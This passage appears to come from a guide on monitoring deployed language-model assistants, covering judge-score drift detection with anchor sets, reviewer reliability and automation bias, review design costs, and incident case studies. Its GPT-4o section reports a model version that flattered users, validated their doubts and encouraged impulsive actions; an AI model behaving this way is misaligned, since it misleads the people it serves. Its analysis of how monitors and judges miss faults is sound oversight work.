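A stricter judge lowers the scores of both anchors and new outputs, so both tests may raise an alarm. If the main test does so first and the guard window ends before the anchor test responds, the procedure wrongly reports a change in the system. Rescoring anchors more often speeds up the anchor test, and a longer window gives it more time. Having the strong judge score more live outputs makes the problem worse, because the main test then reacts sooner to the changed judge. An operator who makes the main test more sensitive therefore has to score anchors more often as well, or wait longer for a verdict.

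Correctly attributing a change to the system rather than the judge doesn't establish that the assistant got worse. Customers may be asking harder questions. An update may also have introduced a style that the unchanged judge wrongly marks down, and the anchors wouldn't reveal this error because they are written in the old style, so someone still has to read a sample of the new outputs.

### What the simulations found

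Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot answers with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, with any change beginning at output 300. Li ran 60 streams for each condition:

| What changed | Correct verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Correct verdicts, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| The system only | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
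| The judge only, to a newer and more lenient model | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge's prompt, to a stricter one (half the streams also had a system fault) | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The last row is for a guard window of 300. The paper's abstract reports 240 of 240 for the TL;DR result, but its detailed table has only two groups of 60 such streams, so the right figure is 120 of 120. The 60 of 60 for the lenient judge may also be slightly too high. Another comparison in the paper reports 97% detection, probably because two alarms came before the change.

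In the lenient-judge case, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. Li calls this a version bump, although the new model is smaller as well as newer. The change raised scores by at most 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the anchor test typically needed about 500 outputs, or 100 anchor scores, to detect it. A false verdict of "system" was easy to avoid because the main test checks only for falls in quality, and a lenient judge raises scores.

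The stricter prompt, which told the same model to choose the lower score when in doubt between two, is the harder case because it pushes the main test towards a false alarm. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams. Widening the window to 300 cut this to 10. The method did better on TL;DR because the prompt lowered scores more there, which made the change in the anchors easier to detect.

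The method fails when it has too few anchors. Li cut the anchors to 50, rescored one after every 20 outputs and artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. With a guard window of 50, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams and 112 of 120 TL;DR streams. An operator relying on these results would be worse off than one with no attribution, because the software would recommend the wrong repair.

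Li also ran ordinary methods on the same anchor scores. The constantly repeated z-test discussed earlier raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, while the betting test raised them on only 3% in both datasets. An older change detector, tuned in advance to limit false alarms, detected the lenient judge in only 8% and 40% of streams in the two datasets.

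At the prices in the paper, a cheap score costs $0.000195 and a strong one $0.00156. Scoring all 50,000 of the support assistant's daily answers with the strong judge would cost $78 a day. With a guard window of 50, Li's main version costs about 0.64 times as much, or $50. The cheap judge costs roughly an eighth of the full price, strong scores of live outputs 30% and anchors 20%. With a window of 300, the cost was 0.68 to 0.71 times the full price in the HelpSteer2 tests of the stricter prompt. A version that costs 0.21 times the full price misses most system faults.

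### How far to trust these results

*Who Drifted* is a preprint by a single author, and no operator has reported using the method on live traffic. Li tested the method only on changes he or she inserted into recorded scores. The 60 streams in each condition reuse the same 1,500 or so items, so they show how the method performs on different samples of those items but give little evidence about other products.

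The recording also leaves out the variation in a real judge's scores between runs. Each judge scored each item once, so the simulated judge always gives an anchor the same score. In practice, this variation will make the starting average slightly wrong, and a sensitive test that runs long enough will eventually report that error as drift. Averaging several rounds of scores at the start would reduce the problem.

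When the judge and the system change together, the verdict is "judge" by design, and this counts as correct in the table. Half of the 120 correct TL;DR verdicts in the last row therefore come from streams that also have a real system fault, so a "judge" verdict does not rule one out. An operator who receives this verdict should distrust the main test until someone has recalibrated the judge, then check the recent outputs again.

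The method also missed 17 of 60 system faults on HelpSteer2. Li had made these faults hard to find by choosing bad answers that the cheap judge rated highly. When the strong judge scored every output, the test missed only about 2% of them. On some criteria, such as verbosity, the cheaper version found almost no faults.

### What an average can miss

Li's test compares each new anchor score with the average gap for the whole set, so ordinary differences between anchors add noise. Comparing each anchor's new score with its own old score removes much of that noise. Sunkavalli tried this comparison with 20 essays scored by both versions of a judge. It detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points in 1,000, needed about 100 essays. This was a single comparison at a known version change, and an operator who repeats it daily needs a test designed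 for repeated checking.

Paired comparison can detect a change in the judge without human labels, by comparing the new judge's scores with the old judge's stored scores. Human labels show whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

Zhang and Yang tested three changes of version in openly published models on 348 proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish changes that need different responses:

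| Change in the judge | What the anchor scores show | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Level | scores shift together and keep their order | adjust the scores or the pass mark |
| Ranking | some outputs overtake others | rescore everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Resolution | most outputs receive the same score | do not use the new judge |

Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each, so a reader of its comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Its average score had risen, which on a chart would look as if the judge had become slightly more lenient. The same version still varied its scores on code reviews, so the anchors should come from the kind of traffic the operator handles.

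With Gemma, the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out in the average, although the judge separated good work from bad more sharply. A test of the average alone could easily miss such a change, so the operator should also count how many anchors switched between pass and fail.

Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. Gemma's move towards strictness was almost three times as large on the anchors as on the wider set of proposals. The anchors understated the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which gave different pass/fail verdicts on 12.5% of the anchors but 33% of the wider set. A small anchor set is good for detecting a shift, but an operator who wants to know how many live verdicts will change has to rescore live outputs.

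### When people change the standard

Anchors depend on the human labels still being right. Shankar and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people's criteria can change while they grade. They named this criteria drift. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that turns a person's criteria and grades into automated checks. The usual task was to check a model's lists of well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets.

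Some participants wanted new criteria after seeing a kind of error they hadn't expected, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, both wanted to require this only of most items. Another change came when an answer led a participant to consider, for the first time, whether "Nike" could be listed without the hashtag if the tweet contained "#Nike". One person twice gave a failing grade to an output they thought acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

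Shankar and colleagues argue that criteria may never settle, because they depend partly on the outputs people have seen, so any update to the system can change them. The evidence is limited, because each session lasted little more than an hour and nobody in the study was monitoring a deployed system. The study shows that people work out their standard while grading, but not that an experienced team's standard changes over months.

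A later study by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, compared criteria written before and after seeing outputs. The participants were experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and five language models. All three groups changed their criteria after seeing the outputs, and the criteria became more alike because every group had started to write about features of those outputs. Experts added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users in response to gaps. The language models did neither, and the researchers warn that models may fit their criteria to flawed answers.

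The two studies suggest opposite responses. Suppose a reviewer notices that the assistant never says when a refund will arrive, and starts to require it. The reviewer has improved the standard, and the pass rate falls although the answers are the same. If a reviewer instead starts passing such answers because nearly all of them omit the date, the assistant's usual answers have become the standard, and the pass rate rises.

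An operator can detect either change by mixing some anchors, unmarked, into the reviewers' normal work and comparing the new labels with the old ones. Together with the judge's scores, this narrows down the cause:

| Judge's scores on the anchors | New human labels on the anchors | Likely cause of a changed pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| same | same | the system or its inputs |
| changed | same | the judge |
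| same | changed | the reviewers' standard |
| changed | changed | the judge and the standard |

Reviewers sometimes label the same output differently the second time, so a few different labels don't show that their standard has shifted. If most of the differences go in one direction or concern one criterion, the standard has probably shifted.

### Keeping scores comparable

The simplest protection is to pin the judge by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model and keeping its prompt and settings unchanged. This prevents planned upgrades from changing the scores, but the operator still depends on the supplier. One of Sunkavalli's judges, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable on the platform partway through the study. Zhang and Yang point out that even a dated version on a supplier's servers is not guaranteed to keep the same weights, so a pinned judge still needs anchors. An operator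 who runs an openly published model on its own machines can keep it indefinitely, but the assistant will keep changing, and an old judge may be poor at recognising new kinds of fault.

When an operator plans to change the judge, running both versions on the same outputs for a while gives the most information. It shows which verdicts will change and whether a new pass mark would be enough. If people also label a random sample of those outputs, the operator learns which judge is right when the two disagree. For the support assistant, scoring 2,000 answers with a second strong judge would cost about $3 at Li's prices, so the human labels would cost more than the scoring. The operator has to run this comparison while the old judge is still available. Storing the old judge's scores on a few thousand varied outputs is a cheap way to prepare for its sudden withdrawal.

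Adjusting the new judge's scores corrects averages much better than individual verdicts. Using 100 human-scored essays, Sunkavalli removed almost all of the false 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions. But with the harshest of the cheap judges, the adjustment still left 26% of all essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. Guo likewise concludes that a pass mark needs to be validated again against human decisions for each version of the judge.

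Relabelling the anchors corrects for a changed standard, and is necessary whenever the right answer changes. After the shop shortens its return period to 14 days, an anchor that promises 30 is still labelled "pass". A judge that has the new policy will fail it, and the anchor test will show judge drift even though the judge is correct. Relabelling all 200 anchors takes about ten hours at three minutes each. The operator then needs a new starting average and should keep the old labels, because last year's scores can't be interpreted without them. Relabelling on a fixed schedule without asking why labels have changed is risky, because it would build any gradual loosening of the standard into the new labels.

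Versioning the written criteria helps separate changes in the system from changes in the rules used to judge it. The team numbers each edition of the criteria and stores every human label and judge score with the edition number, the judge's version and its prompt. When a reviewer proposes a new rule, the team decides whether to adopt it, and from what date, rather than letting individual reviewers start applying it in their grades. Rescoring some older outputs under the new edition then shows how much of a change in the pass rate comes from the rule.

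A judge may not follow a new edition. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations and reversed the meaning of the criteria but left the answers unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed every verdict, but verdicts were reversed in only 16.8% of the Gemma cases and 32.2% of the Llama cases. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. Before relying on a new edition, the operator should check that the judge now fails some anchors that only the new rule forbids.

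## How reliable human reviewers are

Random audits, anchor sets and prediction-powered inference all treat a human reviewer's verdict as correct. But reviewers miss some faults and reject some good answers, and these errors carry over into the operator's estimates.

Suppose a reviewer labels 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are faulty. She catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones, so she labels 270 + 194 = 464 as faulty, and the fault rate appears to be 4.6% instead of 3%. A perfect judge would flag the 300 faulty outputs, but measured against her labels, it would seem to catch only 270 of 464 faults, a sensitivity of 58%. The operator would then probably try to fix the judge.

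### When competent reviewers disagree

Carelessness explains some of the disagreement between reviewers, but two careful people can also apply different standards. One might fail a reply that omits the date of a refund, while the other passes it because the customer didn't ask for the date. An operator who measures an AI judge against only one of these reviewers is partly measuring how closely the judge matches that person's standards.

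In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people and a judge model independently evaluated the same 60 test cases from an application built on a language model. The judge agreed with one person on 80% of the cases (kappa 0.44) and with the other on 73% (kappa 0.15). An operator might have kept the judge after comparing it with only the first person, but would probably have rejected it after comparing it with only the second. The kappas make this difference look more solid than it is, because the judge agreed with the first person on only four more cases (48 against 44), and kappa also depends on how often each person marks an output as a failure.

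Before comparing an AI judge with human reviewers, it helps to have two people label the same outputs and measure how well they agree. If their kappa is 0.5, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them agrees with them about as well as another reviewer would. Rewriting the judge's prompt to match one reviewer more closely may only make it copy that reviewer's habits. The two reviewers should then discuss the cases where they disagree. Some will be mistakes, and others will show that the written criteria need another rule.

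### Accepting the machine's verdict too readily

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. In a summary of human-factors research, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that this bias causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by failing a good answer because the AI judge failed it. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the machine didn't flag.

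In the clearest experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions attributed to a new AI system that did not exist. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
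|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that experts can follow wrong advice, but it doesn't show how often they do so at work.

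*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false positives from AI misled inexperienced readers more than very experienced ones. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The share didn't change for very experienced readers.

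Errors of omission may matter more to an operator, because most answers raise no alarm. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect carries over to text, reviewers may read an answer less carefully when they know that the judge has passed it.

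People also follow wrong advice about text, although a support reviewer, who can check an answer against a written policy, should find bad advice easier to resist than a radiologist looking at a faint shadow does. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received language-model advice with serious errors in three of six written cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unmodified advice. The training didn't prevent this effect, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced it, because every participant had been trained.

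The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task, similar to the work of labelling outputs. Participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Many reviewing tools have this flaw, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing means filling in a form. An operator can fix this by requiring the same steps for both.

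The kind of reviewer also matters. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Where experts did tasks like their own work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. This is a reason to use reviewers who know the business, although Dratsch's radiologists showed automation bias despite being experts.

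People can also remove many errors from machine-written text. The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to notice than wrong statements because the reviewer has to recognise that something is missing. A reviewer would have the same difficulty with a support answer that leaves out the return deadline.

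### Missing faults because they are rare

Even without a machine's advice, people often miss things they seldom encounter. This is called the low-prevalence effect, described in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later laboratory tasks, making targets rarer has by itself raised the share people miss from about 10% to 30–40%.

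Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1–30% of the displays contained a target and searches in which about half did. Rarity hardly changed people's ability to tell a target from other items, but it made them require much more evidence before reporting one, an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. That figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute missed rare targets mainly to lapses of attention, which would call for a different remedy.

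A rise in missed faults would do the most damage in a random audit of unflagged outputs, where faults are rarest. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, reviewers found four faults in a sample of 200 unflagged outputs, which gave an estimate of 180 faults among all 9,000 unflagged outputs. If the reviewers had missed 30% of the faults in that sample, a better estimate would be about 257, and the estimated total would rise from 480 to 557.

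Text reviewers may not err in this direction, though. Someone reading a support answer sees the whole answer and must decide whether it is faulty, which is more like sorting than searching. Caruso and colleagues explain that in sorting experiments without feedback, people often do the opposite and widen the category when clear examples become rare. Reviewers of an improving assistant might therefore begin to fail answers for trivial flaws. This form of criteria drift would keep the recorded fault rate level, so the operator would not notice the improvement.

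### False alarms and fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false ones. Human-factors researchers call the result disuse, the opposite of over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often cause disuse.

Sánchez describes a commercial model that warned staff in hundreds of American hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent check of 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of the model's alerts were false and that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. So many false alerts could cause alarm fatigue, in which staff start to ignore alerts, but the check did not measure how staff responded.

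Support reviewers could easily face worse odds, such as the roughly 28 false alarms for every real one in the earlier example with few faulty answers. As the assistant improves, each alarm deserves less attention, so a reviewer who skims them is responding sensibly to experience. Telling reviewers to concentrate does not change the odds. The operator can raise the threshold for an alarm or fix the causes of recurring false alarms. The operator can also check the logs to see whether reviewers spend less time on each alarm as the number of alarms grows.

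### Losing skill through disuse

If a machine usually finds the faults, people may become worse at finding them unaided. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. Sánchez calls the drop an early signal, because a change in the patients or the season could also explain it.

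A Norwegian trial found no such loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and in 27.2% after the researchers removed it. Among inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

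The two results are less contradictory than they appear. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their trial also could not rule out a substantial loss among experienced doctors, because its margin of error included a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

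Checking a refund against a policy is a different skill from spotting a growth on a moving image, so an operator can learn little from the size of either result. But a reviewer who spends the morning on answers that a judge has already marked, and the afternoon on a random audit without its help, alternates between assisted and unaided work, as in the Polish arrangement. This is a concern because the audit depends on the reviewer's unaided skill.

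### Whether reviewers should see the judge's verdict

The best evidence that AI helps human reviewers comes from breast screening. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and reduced reading workload by 44%. For text, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write critiques of code. Contractors using its critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

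Good advice doesn't always improve a person's judgement. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging AI output, likewise found it hard to help judges who knew that the system was usually but not always right.

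Sánchez suggests an explanation that none of these trials tested. A reader can quickly check a mark on an X-ray because it points to one place, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes almost as much work as reaching one independently. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* is consistent with this. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the machine is easy compared with doing the task alone. So a judge that writes "this answer is misleading" is probably less useful to a reviewer than one that points to the promised refund and the ledger entry showing store credit.

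Reviewers should not see the judge's verdicts when their labels are used to measure the judge. In the earlier example of prediction-powered inference, the judge passed 90% of outputs, and 400 human labels corrected this to 85%, with a margin of error of 3.0 points. Suppose the reviewers had seen the verdicts and adopted them in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The correction would shrink from 5 points to 2.5, giving an estimate of 87.5%. The margin of error would also shrink, to 2.1 points, because the labels and verdicts would agree more often. The estimated range would then be 85.4% to 89.6%, which excludes the correct figure of 85%.

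### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight such policies require of them. Requiring human oversight can then legitimise a flawed system, because having a person involved makes its use look safe. It also shifts responsibility from the agency that chose the system to the employee who approved its output.

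The sepsis model supports part of this argument. Clinicians saw its alerts every day, but each saw one patient at a time and could not tell how it performed across thousands of patients, which researchers discovered only by counting.

An operator can answer some of the criticism by measuring how many known faults its reviewers catch. If reviewers of held answers catch 140 of 200 known faults, the operator can state that they stop about 70% of faults of that kind, and can hire more people or withdraw the system if that is too few. Without such a figure, "a person reviews the outputs" could describe two people reading 300 of 50,000 answers. Green himself wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it. But even well-measured review cannot settle whether an organisation should use the system for that purpose, and it doesn't stop a manager from blaming reviewers for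 the 30% of faults they miss.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

In **blind first review**, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the judge's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. The reviewer can then read the judge's reasons and revise the verdict, and the operator stores both versions. Only the first should be used to measure the judge. The revisions can be used to check whether the judge's reasons help reviewers. If a third person examines 50 changed verdicts and finds that 35 changed for the better, the reasons probably help. Flagged and random answers should arrive mixed together and unmarked, because a separate queue for flagged answers would reveal the judge's verdict.

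Dratsch has proposed other measures, according to RSNA, the North American radiology society, including showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these.

**Planting known faults** among the ordinary work has better experimental support. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Of the 250 ordinary displays, 10% contained either one. In one experiment with 81 students, adding 50 displays with a known target raised the share of targets students found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms.

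Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. For the letter that appeared in 80% of the planted displays, detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. An operator who plants only wrong return periods should therefore not expect reviewers to get better at noticing a false promise of a refund. The planted faults need to vary and look like real ones, and software must exclude them from the fault rate.

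Reviewers should probably be told when they miss a planted fault, but not told "correct" after each good answer. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people at once when they have missed a planted target, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, since nearly all of it confirms that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* mentions an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms, so the operator should plant some known good answers too.

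Planted faults can also be used to measure each reviewer's detection rate, but this is slow. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 could have a true rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so it takes months of results, or results pooled across the team, to tell whether detection is falling.

**Double review of a subset** gives a running measure of how often reviewers disagree and a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, a second finds 18 in the same outputs, and 12 are in both lists. The first reviewer found 12 of the second's 18, or two thirds. If she finds two thirds of all faults, there are about 20 / (2/3) = 30. The two together found 26, so they missed about 4. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to see.

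Becker and colleagues note that one experiment found a second reader helps catch more rare targets, while another found no benefit. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI.

The evidence for **rotation and capped workloads** is less direct. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and the work of Dewis and colleagues on wandering attention suggests the same. Neither gives a safe number of reviews per day. *For the record* reports that editing one draft clinical note took an average of 4.5 minutes in a simulation, so a quota that allows one minute per output could leave reviewers too little time to check anything. The operator can find a limit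 by comparing how many planted faults people catch in the first and last hours of a shift, pooled over several months. Rotating reviewers between assisted and unaided work may help preserve their skill, but the Polish doctors were doing both when their unaided detection fell. If the loss is temporary, as the Norwegian trial suggests, a longer period without the judge before someone joins the random audit may work better than alternating within a day.

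## Cost, delay, privacy and response in production

Blind review, planted faults and double review all take reviewers' time, which costs far more than a judge's scores. An operator with fixed reviewing hours therefore has to decide what to give up for them.

### Four designs and their costs

In the earlier example, 1,500 of the support assistant's 50,000 daily answers (3%) are faulty. The judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour including overheads, a three-minute review costs $1.50, and reviewing all 50,000 answers would cost $75,000 a day. At Li's prices, a strong score costs $0.00156 and a cheap one $0.000195, so one human review costs as much as about 960 strong scores.

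The operator could choose among these designs:

- People only: reviewers read a random 300 answers a day.
- Strong judge only: the judge scores every answer, and nobody reads any.
- Cheap judge with escalation: the cheap judge scores every answer and passes the 30% it is least sure of to the strong judge. Reviewers read a random 300 of the answers that the two judges flag.
- Escalation with audit: the judges work in the same way, but reviewers read 150 random flagged answers and 150 random unflagged ones. Each day the judges also rescore 2,000 stored answers, including 200 anchors with human labels.

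For simplicity, this example assumes that the pair of judges is as accurate as the strong judge alone and that reviewers recognise every fault they read. The fault rate then rises from 3% to 5%, which adds 1,000 faulty answers a day. The judges may detect the new faults as reliably as the old ones, or they may miss all the new ones. The operator notices the change once the typical count since it began has less than a 1 in 500 probability of occurring by chance.

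| Design | Cost per day | Faults confirmed by people | Faults neither flagged nor read | Time to notice if judges recognise the new faults | Time to notice if judges pass them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $450 | 9 | 1,491 | 3 days | 3 days |
| Strong judge only | $78 | 0 | 300 | 1 day | never |
| Cheap judge with escalation | $483 | 60 | 300 | 1 day | never |
| Escalation with audit | $484 | 31 | 299 | 1 day | 2 days |

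The fault counts are for a normal day, before the change. "Never" means the design gives no warning, though customers may still complain. If the judges pass all the new faults, they raise about 100 fewer flags a day, because they used to flag a tenth of the good answers that the faulty ones have replaced.

The audit adds almost nothing to the cost, but people confirm about half as many faults. With it, the operator learns about the hidden faults after roughly 2,000 extra faulty answers. Without it, the operator never learns about them. Sampling unflagged answers is efficient because they normally contain so few faults that an increase is easier to detect. A sample of 150 contains one fault on average before the change and between four and five after it.

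A change in the AI judge can add more flags than a real decline in quality. If an update raises the judge's false-flag rate from 10% to 12%, the judge flags 970 more answers a day, while the real decline adds only 700. Rescoring the 2,000 stored answers costs about $1.30 a day and would newly flag about 39 good ones. Rescoring only the 200 anchors would newly flag about four, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

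For $153 a day, an operator with less money could combine the strong judge with reviews of 50 randomly chosen unflagged answers. This would reveal the hidden faults in about five days, making it much better value than the judge alone.

These figures leave out engineers' time and the work of writing criteria. Longer texts also cost more to judge. If each score cost ten times as much, as it might for an agent's full transcript, the strong judge would cost $780 a day, more than the reviewers. If the reviewers were doctors at $120 an hour, 300 reviews would cost $1,800.

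### Checking before or after delivery

Many assistants display an answer while the model is still writing it, but a judge that checks the whole answer before the customer sees it can't start until the model finishes. If the first words normally appear after one second, the full answer takes eight seconds and the judge takes two, the customer waits ten seconds instead of one to see any text. Answers that need a second judge take longer.

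Having people read all 6,050 flagged answers a day before delivery would take about 50 reviewers and cost $9,075. A better rule is to hold an answer when

chance of a fault × harm a reviewer could prevent > cost of review + cost of delay.

Suppose the delay costs the shop $1 in lost goodwill, so a held answer costs $2.50 in total. About one flagged answer in five is faulty, so holding one is worthwhile if the fault would do more than about $12.60 of harm. An unflagged answer has about one chance in 146 of being faulty, so the harm would have to exceed about $366. The shop should therefore hold answers that promise refunds above $500 even when the judge passes them, provided they are faulty about as often as other answers it passes. Reviewing 100 of these a day would take five hours and cost $150. A flagged answer about opening hours probably isn't worth holding.

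The customer needs some reply in the meantime. Alenezi describes fallbacks such as fixed rules, stored responses and simpler models for outputs that fail a check. The operator should count how often these fallbacks are used. If their share of replies rises from 1% to 5%, the assistant has become less useful, even if no more faulty answers reach customers.

Checking afterwards is enough when the damage can still be repaired. If a shop's assistant gives a customer the wrong return period, the shop can send a correction the next morning. Money the assistant has sent to the wrong card may be much harder to recover. Actions that are hard to reverse should therefore be checked beforehand, while most ordinary answers can be checked later in the audit.

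### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fairly frankly how this version got through the company's checks.

OpenAI's tests on stored questions generally looked good, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly look for sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company gave the good test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

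The user trial was probably weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's trials also use such ratings to measure success, so a model that had learned to please raters should do well in them. OpenAI's early assessment was that adding the ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

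By Sunday, two days after the GPT‑4o update finished rolling out, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm and began restoring the old version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days included a great many conversations.

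OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that behaviour problems could block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's judgement and the user trial looks good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

Blocking every release that makes a tester uneasy would be expensive, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how often such doubts are wrong. Testing the doubt costs less. If a tester feels that a model has become too agreeable, a colleague can give the old and new versions fifty weak essays and count how often each version identifies the main weakness.

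### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's problems in the late summer of 2025 came from the machinery that runs its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped:

| Bug | Models affected | Began | Fix or reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4, reaching the last platform by September 18 |
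| Stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious code errors appeared in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| The system sometimes discarded the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | late August | September 4 to 12 for Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 |

A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the third bug. Engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Afterwards, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

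Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers sharply increased the number of misdirected requests. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

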